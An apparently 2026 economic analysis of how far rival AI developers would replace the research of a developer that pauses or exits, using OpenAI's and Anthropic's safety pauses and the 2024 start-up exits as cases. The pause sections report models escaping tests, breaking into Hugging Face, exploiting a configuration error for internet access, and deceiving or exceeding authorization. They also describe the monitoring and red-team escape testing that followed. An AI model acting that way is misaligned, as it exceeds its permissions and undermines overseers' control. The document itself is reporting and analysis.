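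According to its accounts, Anthropic had sales of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. If rivals had won 80% of those sales, they would have taken in about $13 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar after paying for marketing, partners' fees and the computing used to serve customers. At the same margin, rivals would have had about $8.6 billion left, more than the estimated $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on computing for research and internal use.

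But rivals would not necessarily have spent that money on extra research. The table shows the replacement rate for Anthropic's spending on research computing, depending on what share of the $8.6 billion rivals put into research computing.

| Share of the money that pays for extra research computing | Replacement rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15% |
| 30% | 44% |
| 50% | 73% |

In the first year, the 10% row seems the most realistic for developers as well funded as Anthropic. A company with more than $100 billion in cash can already afford more chips than it can get, so another few billion dollars would change little. If chips are scarce, some of the extra spending would only raise their price. The company would also need some of its chips to serve the new customers.

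The rate could rise in the second and third years, as A, B and C order more capacity because their sales have grown. A smaller developer that lacked cash might increase its research much sooner, but it would be less likely to build the next frontier model. The money would mostly pay for chips and researchers that rivals took over from D, so adding this replacement rate to the rates for chips and staff would count the same work twice.

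## What happened when developers paused or left

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work on frontier models. In 2024, three smaller companies gave up trying to build such models. We can look at these cases to see whether other developers made up for the lost work, although most of them are poor tests of this.

### What a good test needs

A natural experiment is an event that changes one thing without changing the rest, as a researcher would in a laboratory. To measure a replacement rate this way, an economist would need to know when D stopped and how much less work it did. D would also have to stop for a reason that didn't affect A, B and C, such as a fire in its data centre or a quarrel among its owners. The economist would also need figures for the rivals' research before and after D stopped, to separate their response from growth they had already planned.

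An accident that frightened every developer would be a poor test of replacement, because the developers that kept going would also cut their own plans. Suppose A, B and C together expect to have 360 units of research compute by the end of the year, and D expects to have 120. After an accident, D stops, and its rivals add 18 units in response, so the replacement rate is 15%. But the accident also leads A, B and C to cut their own plans by 5%, which is also 18 units. They finish the year with the 360 units they had planned, and an observer would wrongly conclude that they had replaced nothing.

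### OpenAI's pauses

The developers paused because some of their models had broken into outside systems or reached the internet without permission, and because they wanted better security before training more capable models. OpenAI's pauses mostly affected reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and its scores shape its later behaviour.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | How it ended |
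|---|---|---|
| Two weeks between late July and 18 August | Reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The run restarted |
| 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Both resumed after 11 days |
| Late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

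In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each type of job before letting it resume. Fortune (2026) reported in August that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

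Neither that announcement nor OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the start and end dates of the two-week halt. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI says the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune (2026) reported in September that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record high in mid-August, when the largest run was still on hold. Both statements can be true, because a small test and a run on many thousands of chips each count as one experiment. Outsiders cannot tell from them how much research OpenAI withdrew, or even whether its total research compute fell.

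Some of the slowdown will outlast the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors, so a developer with a fixed number of chips for both could do about a sixth less of that work. Rivals that adopted similar monitoring would lose capacity too.

The September pause was broader but shorter. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape its research systems, and fixed the flaws they found before resuming training.

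OpenAI disclosed this pause about five days after it began, but did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that relied on public statements could therefore have spent three weeks responding to a pause that had already ended.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept an improved product from customers but didn't stop OpenAI from working on the next version. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In the meantime they could use GPT-6 Astra, as well as the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models that OpenAI had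 released in September, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches. Rivals could have narrowed that lead without doing any extra work, and Anthropic could continue its research while it withheld the model.

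Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 after its launch also interrupted a product. The company had a successor, Fable 5.1, on the market by early September.

Anthropic paused some research in the summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted outside cyber-security tests and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

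The November delay to pretraining was the clearest case of Anthropic holding back frontier research. Tech Trenches notes that the company's prospectus mentioned a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay brought it wide press coverage. Rivals who read the prospectus therefore had time to respond before most of the public knew.

The delay was still in effect in early December. By then Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and had begun training sensitive models on isolated groups of chips. UA.News reports that the company would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

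Anthropic also introduced a shorter wait of 14 days after training each new frontier model. During that time, it would not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable, but it could use it for safety and security. If Anthropic published the dates, researchers could compare many short waits instead of relying on one pause. But a rival could do little in 14 days, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

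### What rivals said and did

On 14 August, a week after OpenAI said it was slowing the release of Astra, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause because of the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The post of 31 August showed that Anthropic had nevertheless paused some of its work, probably at about the same time as OpenAI, which a researcher relying on the earlier statement would have missed.

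Meta publicly opposed a coordinated slowdown. In September, Zuckerberg said each company was responsible for making its own technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he thought companies with safety concerns could pause on their own. Meta had already done something similar when it delayed Muse for months, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months but Rejects Calls* (2026).

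In October, Zuckerberg repeated that safety should be part of a laboratory's daily work, not a reason to stop development. Portfolio's *Kimondta a techóriás vezére* (2026) reports that Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. That budget shows that Meta had the means to take over some of OpenAI's or Anthropic's work, but not that it did, since Meta had probably committed most of the money before OpenAI first paused.

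The following month, Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, said that Zuckerberg had asked developers, including Meta, to use most of their compute for customers' needs and less for models that improve themselves. Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) notes that Wang had not specified the changes he wanted. If Meta followed Zuckerberg's advice, it could replace a paused competitor's sales without replacing much of its research.

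Other developers spoke more favourably of slowing down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four largest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. This was eight days before OpenAI's second training pause began, so they can't have been responding to it. Just before Wang's remarks in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on how well researchers could understand and supervise their models. A few hours after Amodei's essay on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass people.

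These statements may have made a joint slowdown more likely, but they aren't evidence of how much research anyone is doing. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, has accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits, as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

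No rival appears to have announced a hiring drive or a compute deal in response to a pause. Anthropic and Google had agreed their large leases with SpaceX by July, before OpenAI announced its August pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI by then. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, a pause for safety can make recruiting harder for rivals by giving worried staff a reason to stay.

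### Why new models don't reveal a response

Anthropic and Meta appeared to be ahead of OpenAI soon after its August pause. Willison quotes an assessment by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, in which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3 both scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a general index. A frontier model takes months to train, improve and test, so Anthropic and Meta must have done most of the work on these models before OpenAI paused.

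Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second training pause began and before the pause was public. Meta released Muse Wonder in October. According to SDP Noticias' *Zuckerberg afirma que Meta alcanzó la frontera de la IA*, Meta said the model beat Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on some tests. Meta could hardly have built such a model from scratch within weeks of OpenAI's pause.

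A developer's releases don't show when it has paused its research. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest reinforcement learning run. It had built the model with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month it had originally planned to start pretraining their successor.

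A rival can release a nearly finished model sooner than planned, perhaps to win customers from a competitor in difficulty. That would make up for the competitor's lost sales, but it wouldn't speed up research. Developers also time releases for other reasons. GPT-6.2 Astra came out two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, although OpenAI has not said that it chose the date because of the listing.

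If a rival had responded to an August pause by starting an extra training run, customers might not have seen the result until well into 2027. Analysts could see a change sooner with monthly figures for rivals' research compute, new large training runs or experiments. OpenAI voluntarily published its number of experiments per researcher. If every developer published similar figures, with a separate count of large runs, researchers could compare them before and after a pause.

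Even with perfect data on models' abilities, nobody would notice the effect of a two-week pause. Suppose D stops using half of its 100 units of research compute for 14 days, and A, B and C immediately replace all of it, raising their combined total from 300 units to 350. If a fifth more compute makes a developer about a tenth faster, as in the earlier example, they advance roughly 8% faster for two weeks and gain little more than a day. Small differences in testing or marketing can easily move a release by that much.

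### Everyone had reasons to slow down

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported that their models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes how a Meta model in development got into another organization's system because a testing company had set up the test incorrectly. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cybersecurity tests. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026).

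Developers also faced pressure from their staff and from politicians. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, asked the American government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Siegler (2026) explains in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the White House planned to vet the most capable models before their wide release. That vetting could delay a model whether or not a competitor had paused.

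Some of the political pressure was against slowing down. In September, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. If his view influenced developers, they would have worked faster than the accidents alone would suggest, and a researcher who ignored this influence might overestimate how much they were making up for others that had paused or left.

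Siegler considers less flattering reasons why developers may have paused: to cut spending before selling shares to the public, to make it harder for new companies to compete, or to cope with a shortage of compute. A developer that announced a safety pause because it was short of chips would have withdrawn less research than it claimed, since it couldn't have done all the work anyway.

Several developers slowed down together in 2026. The incidents and political pressure explain this at least as well as some race models' prediction that when one company pauses, others follow. Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed Muse for months, so Meta's delay probably began before OpenAI announced any pause in training.

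Researchers could partly separate these explanations by comparing developers that had reported serious incidents with developers that had not. If the developers with no reported incidents also slowed down right after OpenAI announced its pause, OpenAI's example would be a more likely cause. But this wouldn't settle the matter, because what happened at OpenAI could also have alarmed them.

### Three companies that left in 2024

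Inflection, Adept and Character.AI each found it very expensive to compete with much larger companies. All three gave up building frontier models within five months of one another, and large technology companies hired their founders and other staff.

| Company | Where staff went | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection, March 2024 | Two founders and most of about 70 employees joined Microsoft | Its chatbot, Pi, stayed open, but the company turned to business customers |
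| Adept, June 2024 | Its chief executive and much of its team joined Amazon | It continued to develop software agents for businesses |
| Character.AI, August 2024 | Its two founders and about 30 of 130 employees joined Google | Its service continued, increasingly using other companies' freely available models |

These cases avoid the main problem with the 2026 pauses, because the cost of competing hurt a start-up much more than it hurt Microsoft, Amazon or Google. They also have clear dates. But nobody outside those three large companies can measure how much their research changed as a result, and the start-ups did only a small part of the industry's work. Inflection had planned a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips, while Meta alone expected to own 350,000 by the end of 2024. Even if other developers had fully replaced Inflection's planned cluster, the increase would have been hard to see.

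Staff moved quickly in all three cases partly because a larger company had arranged the move. Each buyer also paid to license the start-up's technology, so the researchers could lawfully keep using some of their earlier work. If D closed without such an agreement, its researchers would have to leave its code behind and look for jobs separately. The 2024 cases therefore show how quickly a rival can absorb a team when both sides want it to. Rivals would probably take longer to absorb D's team if its leaders had closed it to slow AI down.

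At Microsoft, the new staff took much longer to produce a competitive model. In August 2025, 17 months after Inflection's founders arrived, Microsoft's AI division released a preview of its first large language model trained entirely in-house. It entered a popular public ranking in 13th place. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had restricted its own work on artificial general intelligence, so the delay doesn't show that the team had become less able. But measured by number of employees, replacement was almost complete in the spring of 2024, well before Microsoft had a comparable model of its own.

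Amazon took less time to release something close to what Adept had been building, which was AI that could use ordinary software on a person's behalf. In March 2025, nine months after Adept's chief executive moved to Amazon, his laboratory there released Nova Act, which carries out tasks in a web browser. The research evidently continued at Amazon. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had also released agents that could operate a computer, so customers would probably have had similar products even if Adept's team had stopped work.

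Few people seem to have missed Inflection's frontier research. Its last major model before the deal came close to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. Britain's competition authority approved the deal in September 2024, after finding that Pi had a very small share of chatbot use in the country and put little pressure on competitors. That finding is about competition for users, so it doesn't rule out that Inflection's researchers would have made an important discovery if they had stayed.

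Most Character.AI users didn't need to find a replacement, because the service continued. It had about 20 million users a month, and the company could serve them without training its own frontier model. Google gained researchers from the start-up but few of its users.

Its founders' move may even have sped up progress at the frontier. One of them, Noam Shazeer, had helped invent the transformer, the design behind most large language models. Google made him a joint technical lead of Gemini, its main family of models, which gave him access to far more compute than before. Gemini improved greatly over the next year, but many other people worked on it, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to his return to Google. Still, the case resembles the earlier example in which a follower's exit helps the leaders by giving them its resources.

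### Developers that fell behind

Larger developers have also fallen behind without withdrawing. After its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in April 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired Wang, its co-founder. In October 2026, Zuckerberg said Meta had reached the frontier. So a rich company can return to the leading group after about 18 months behind it. The frontier kept advancing in the meantime, but this doesn't show whether other developers would make up for one that slows down, because Meta had increased its spending.

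Meta's setback shows how users can replace a follower's models. Many software developers had built on Llama because it was free to download. During 2025, more of them switched to models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models were already improving quickly. These companies took over part of Llama's role without needing Meta's chips or staff.

xAI leased many of its chips to competitors in 2026 but continued to train its own models, so its apparent loss of standing wasn't a withdrawal either. Siegler also describes Google as having fallen behind again by August. The chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had meanwhile said they could accept others taking the lead at the frontier, although both companies were still developing models. If D exited, Microsoft and Amazon might prefer to rent its chips to the remaining leaders instead of replacing its research themselves.

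No leading developer in these cases stopped its frontier research for even six months. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its latest models twice, once for two weeks and once for 11 days. It held back its largest run for longer, but restarted it less than two months after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's long delay with Mythos affected a release, not research. The companies that left for good in 2024 were followers. If a leader stopped for longer, its rivals would have time to expand, and it would become clear whether they did so or slowed down instead.

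Anthropic's pretraining delay could become a better test if it lasts well beyond January. According to the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym, Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident, so rivals may have had fewer reasons of their own to slow down at the same time. Researchers could compare rivals' job postings, chip rentals and large training runs over the following year with forecasts made before 26 October, when the prospectus first mentioned the delay. They would also need Anthropic to disclose how much compute it had withheld from capabilities research.

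## Combining the evidence into one estimate

Within a year of D's exit, its rivals might acquire 60% of its research compute and hire the equivalent of 40% of its researchers. We can't yet tell from these figures how much later anyone would build a dangerous model, because research needs chips and people together, and a third more of both doesn't make progress a third faster.

### When the chips arrive without the people

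Suppose A, B and C take over all of D's chips but hire none of its staff. They then have as many chips as the four developers had, but only three quarters as many researchers. If every experiment needs a fixed number of chips and a fixed amount of researchers' time, the extra chips add no research, because there are too few researchers to use them. But if researchers can use the extra chips to test ideas they would otherwise have to think through, A, B and C replace some of D's research.

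Economists measure how easily a company can replace researchers with chips using the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the company increases its chips per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips. If the elasticity is zero, the company needs chips and researchers in fixed proportions. If it is well above 1, extra chips can make up for much of a shortage of researchers.

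Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of their model gave 2.58, which would mean that chips and researchers are good substitutes. The other gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it suggests that the two are needed in fixed proportions.

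The two versions rest on different interpretations of the same history. Over the decade, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and developers used far more of it per researcher. That looks like companies switching from an expensive input to a cheap one, which produces the high estimate. The low estimate comes from assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. Under that assumption, developers bought more computing mainly to keep up with the size of models.

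Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of each developer's training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the low estimate badly wrong. The high estimate fell to 0.89 under a different way of pricing compute.

Later work hasn't settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the 2025 findings inconclusive, even though Whitfill and Wu co-wrote it. It also cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, roughly the reverse of what Whitfill and Wu assumed. Other papers assume an answer instead of measuring one. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for example, treats compute for experiments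 as the only input that matters, partly to keep the calculation simple.

AI researchers interviewed in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected the wait for experiments to limit progress even if AI did most of the thinking. But they expected AI to learn much more from the same chips by designing experiments better and stopping failing ones early. *TasteVal* (2026) tested something similar by making an AI system doing research think for longer between experiments. The system became 1.38 times as efficient with compute, but its total cost rose by 53%. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18 times, so the extra thinking may have achieved nothing.

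The table shows how much substitution matters for D. It gives chips and researchers equal weight and assumes the developers had no surplus of either before D left. The rates for chips and staff come from the ranges already estimated, except the 30% of chips after three months, which is a guess.

| What rivals gain | Research replaced, fixed proportions | Research replaced, elasticity of 2.58 |
|---|---|---|
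| All of D's chips and none of its staff | 0% | 49% |
| Three months after an exit: 30% of chips, 16% of staff | 16% | 23% |
| One year after an exit: 60% of chips, 40% of staff | 40% | 50% |
| One year into a pause: 25% of chips, no staff | 0% | 12% |

The elasticity matters more in the debate about whether AI could rapidly improve itself than it does here. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.83, in which even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. For this estimate, 0.83 gives almost the same answer as 2.58, because one developer's exit removes at most a quarter of the industry's inputs. If rivals gained all of D's chips and none of its staff, they would replace 46% of its research at an elasticity of 0.83 and 49% at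 2.58. The estimate would change much only if chips and staff had to be used in nearly fixed proportions.

### From research effort to months

The research elasticity is the percentage by which the pace of progress rises when research compute rises by 1%. Gan assumes 0.5, so a developer needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. People working in parallel often duplicate one another's work, which is one reason to expect a value below 1. There is little evidence for any particular value. A researcher on Google's Gemini guessed that ten times more compute would make the programme "maybe five times faster", according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* That implies an elasticity of 0.7.

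Suppose that the four developers are level and would reach some dangerous capability in 24 months at a constant pace. D exits, and A, B and C replace a share R of its research, divided equally among them. If everyone builds on one pool of knowledge, what matters is the total:

months to the goal = 24 ÷ √((300 + 100 × R) ÷ 400)

If each developer works alone and learns nothing from the others, what matters is how much each rival has:

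months to the goal = 24 ÷ √(1 + R ÷ 3)

| Replacement rate | Months to the goal, one pool | Months to the goal, separate work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.7 | 24.0 |
| 30% | 26.4 | 22.9 |
| 72% | 24.9 | 21.6 |
| 100% | 24.0 | 20.8 |

When developers work separately, D's research never helped A, so A loses nothing when D stops and gains whatever chips and staff it takes over. The frontier then moves faster even though total research falls, as in the earlier example of a follower's exit. When developers share one pool of knowledge, D's exit delays everyone unless rivals replace all of its research. A research elasticity of 0.7 would make both effects larger. At 30% replacement, for example, developers would reach the shared goal after 27.5 months instead of 26.4.

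Real developers fall somewhere between these cases. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The training compute of the best models grew by a factor of about 5,000, while improvements in technique that spread across the field had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. If every doubling counts equally, the shared improvements made up about 19% of the combined gain.

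Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggest a larger role for technique. In these estimates, efficiency improves 3 to 10 times a year, while training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year. Technique would then account for about 40% to 60% of progress. The part due to shared techniques must be smaller, because developers keep some of their methods secret.

Suppose A's pace depends partly on the common pool and partly on its own compute. If rivals replace 60% of D's research, D's exit slows A only if the pool accounts for more than about 65% of A's progress. If they replace only 30%, the threshold is about 35%. So when a developer that is level with its rivals shuts down and most of its chips and staff go to them, frontier progress probably speeds up slightly. This is tentative because Mertens and colleagues used a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and their data end before AI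 agents did much of the research.

Developers also differ in how much they get from each chip. Mertens and colleagues found that some produced small models up to 61 times more efficiently than others, although such differences mattered much less at the frontier. If A gets twice as much from each chip as D did, A can do with 60 of D's units what D did with 120.

### Why growing compute shortens every delay

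A constant pace exaggerates these effects, because developers keep adding chips. At a constant pace, a developer that halved its research compute would take 25.5 months to cover what it would otherwise have covered in 18. In Gan's formula it takes 22.1. Compute doubles every six months, so the slower developer reaches each later stage with more chips than it would have had at full speed:

2^(new months ÷ 12) = 1 + √(original research share ÷ new research share) × (2^(original months ÷ 12) − 1)

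For the 24-month goal, the formula roughly halves both effects. If developers share one pool of knowledge and replacement is 30%, reaching the goal takes 25.3 months instead of 26.4. If developers work separately and rivals take over everything, rivals reach it after 22.2 months instead of 20.8. Both results assume that rivals also take over the same share of D's later chip orders.

The same growth determines how much of a pause a developer can later make up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates that a developer starting a year late could follow the original path with one eighth of its compute instead of half, because it would have four times as many chips in total. If it still used half, it would partly catch up. Suppose D works alone, pauses for the first 12 of the 24 months, and keeps receiving chips. By Gan's formula, D then reaches the goal after about 27.9 months,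 a delay of only about four months. The delay is longer if D runs out of money or staff during the pause.

### How long a lost lead stays lost

If developers work separately, D's exit delays the frontier only if D's lead is longer than the time its rivals save. At 60% replacement and a constant pace, each rival reaches the goal in 21.9 months instead of 24. If D was three months ahead, it would have reached the goal after 21 months, so its exit delays the goal by about 0.9 months. If D was only one month ahead, its exit brings the goal forward by 1.1 months.

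The more distant the goal, the more time rivals have to make up D's lead with their extra speed. With a three-month lead and 60% replacement, D's exit does not delay the frontier in reaching any goal more than about 34 months away. But if the rivals get only D's existing chips, their extra speed fades as those chips become a smaller share of the total, and they may never make up the lead.

If rivals keep up their old pace, the delay to the frontier can't exceed D's lead over the next developer. Epoch AI's capability scores suggest that this lead is often short. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025. OpenAI released a model with a slightly higher score 23 days later, Anthropic took 11 weeks, and Meta took less than five months. The margins of error are several points wide, so some of these developers may have caught up sooner or later than the dates suggest. Release dates also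 don't reflect any earlier internal use.

Models that anyone can download give a longer limit, which would matter if all the leading developers stopped. Epoch AI found that these open models lagged by four months between January and May 2026, a month longer than in its earlier analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

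The true gap may be longer, because developers can tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones. On Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture, described in *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind. A range of four to eight months therefore seems reasonable.

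Followers catch up quickly partly because of what they learn from the leaders. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. The release still showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Some followers also train on the output of the leaders' models. The paper cites Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

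Followers could still copy A, B or C if only D left. But if all four left, followers would have nothing new to copy and would probably need much longer than eight months to advance by the same amount again.

### Measuring the response directly

All these conversions depend on assumptions about how research works. A researcher could instead measure what rivals do when a developer withdraws. For each developer and quarter, the researcher would record research compute, research staff, and money raised and spent, then fit an equation such as:

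growth in a rival's effort after h quarters = its usual growth + b × effort D withdrew + effect of other conditions + error

The other conditions would include chip prices and safety incidents. If b is 0.2, each rival adds 0.2 units for every unit D withdraws, so three similar rivals together replace 60% of what D withdraws. Fitting the equation separately for one, four and eight quarters would give a replacement rate for each period.

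Economists often deal with shocks that affect everyone by subtracting the average change in each quarter. Here, that would also remove the response the researcher wants to measure, because A, B and C all respond to D's exit at the same time. The researcher could instead compare rivals that had different opportunities to gain from the exit. Suppose A rents from the same cloud company as D and B does not. If A grows faster than B after D leaves, A has probably taken over some of D's chips. But the comparison would miss anything A and B both did in response.

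An outside event that affects only D, such as a fire in its data centre, would help more. The researcher would first estimate how much the event reduced D's effort, then test whether rivals changed their own effort in response to that reduction.

Whitfill and Wu used a similar method to study a different question, with local wages as the outside cause. Pay for skilled workers in London affects what DeepMind spends on researchers, but probably doesn't change how AI research works. A sudden rise in London wages could likewise lead DeepMind to hire less without directly affecting developers in California. But modest wage changes would produce only small withdrawals, and rivals' responses would be hard to detect.

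Even a large withdrawal would give an imprecise estimate of the replacement rate. Suppose D withdraws 100 units, and year-ahead forecasts of research compute for each of its three rivals are typically off by 15 units. If the three errors are independent, the total error is typically about 26 units. A measured replacement rate of 60% would then have a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 111%. Narrowing the interval to 20 percentage points either side of the estimate would take six or seven comparable withdrawals, and no leading developer has yet made one.

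Adding more quarters of data wouldn't solve this. Four developers observed for five years give 80 quarterly observations, but if only one of them withdrew in that time, the researcher has seen only one response to a withdrawal. Estimates are also less precise for small slowdowns. If D withdraws 20 units instead of 100, the same forecast errors make the interval five times as wide.

Much of the necessary data is also private. Cunningham and colleagues list what developers could publish:

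- research staff, separated from engineers and other employees
- compute used for experiments, by quarter
- compute used to run AI models that do research
- total research spending, with an index of what chips and staff cost
- training compute for models released since 2024

No public figures were found for how much developers spend on running AI models for research. This gap is serious because a rival could respond to D's exit by running many more coding agents, and the change would not show in its headcount or its total number of chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The index of costs matters because chips become cheaper while pay does not, so a developer's research can grow while its spending stays level.

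Experiments inside companies could provide some answers before a developer exits. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that existing data are less reliable than most people realise and that experiments are the best way to improve them. A developer could randomly give some teams more chips and others more staff, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest a cheaper survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

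To estimate replacement, the survey should ask about a third more instead of twice as much, because A, B and C would each gain a third if they divided up everything D had. Managers who expected little from a third more chips alone, but a great deal from a third more of both, would be describing something close to fixed proportions. Their answers would be guesses, but guesses by the people who decide how to use the chips.

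### A range for each period

Until better data exist, the estimates for chips and staff support these rough ranges for an exit:

| Time after D exits | Share of D's research that rivals replace | Main limit on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 15–25% | Hiring, and adapting to unfamiliar chips |
| One year | 40–70% | D's staff refusing to join or starting companies |
| Two years | 30–75% | Getting the chips D would have bought |

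The two-year range again assumes that D's compute would have quadrupled each year. It also assumes that rivals get all of D's old chips and between a quarter and three quarters of its later orders, and that they can hire enough people to use the chips.

These ranges all leave out changes in how hard rivals choose to race. Suppose rivals have taken over enough of D's resources to replace 60% of its research, which brings their total to 360 units. If D's exit also makes them 5% more cautious, they use only 342 units, and the replacement rate falls to 42%. If it makes them 5% more eager, the rate rises to 78%.

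The midpoints of the three ranges average about 40%, but this average is misleading for most purposes. It is about twice the likely rate in the first three months after an exit, far too high for a six-week pause, and doesn't show how uncertain the second year is. The same 40% corresponds to a delay of two months if developers share their knowledge, but to an arrival about a month and a half earlier if they work separately and D had no lead.
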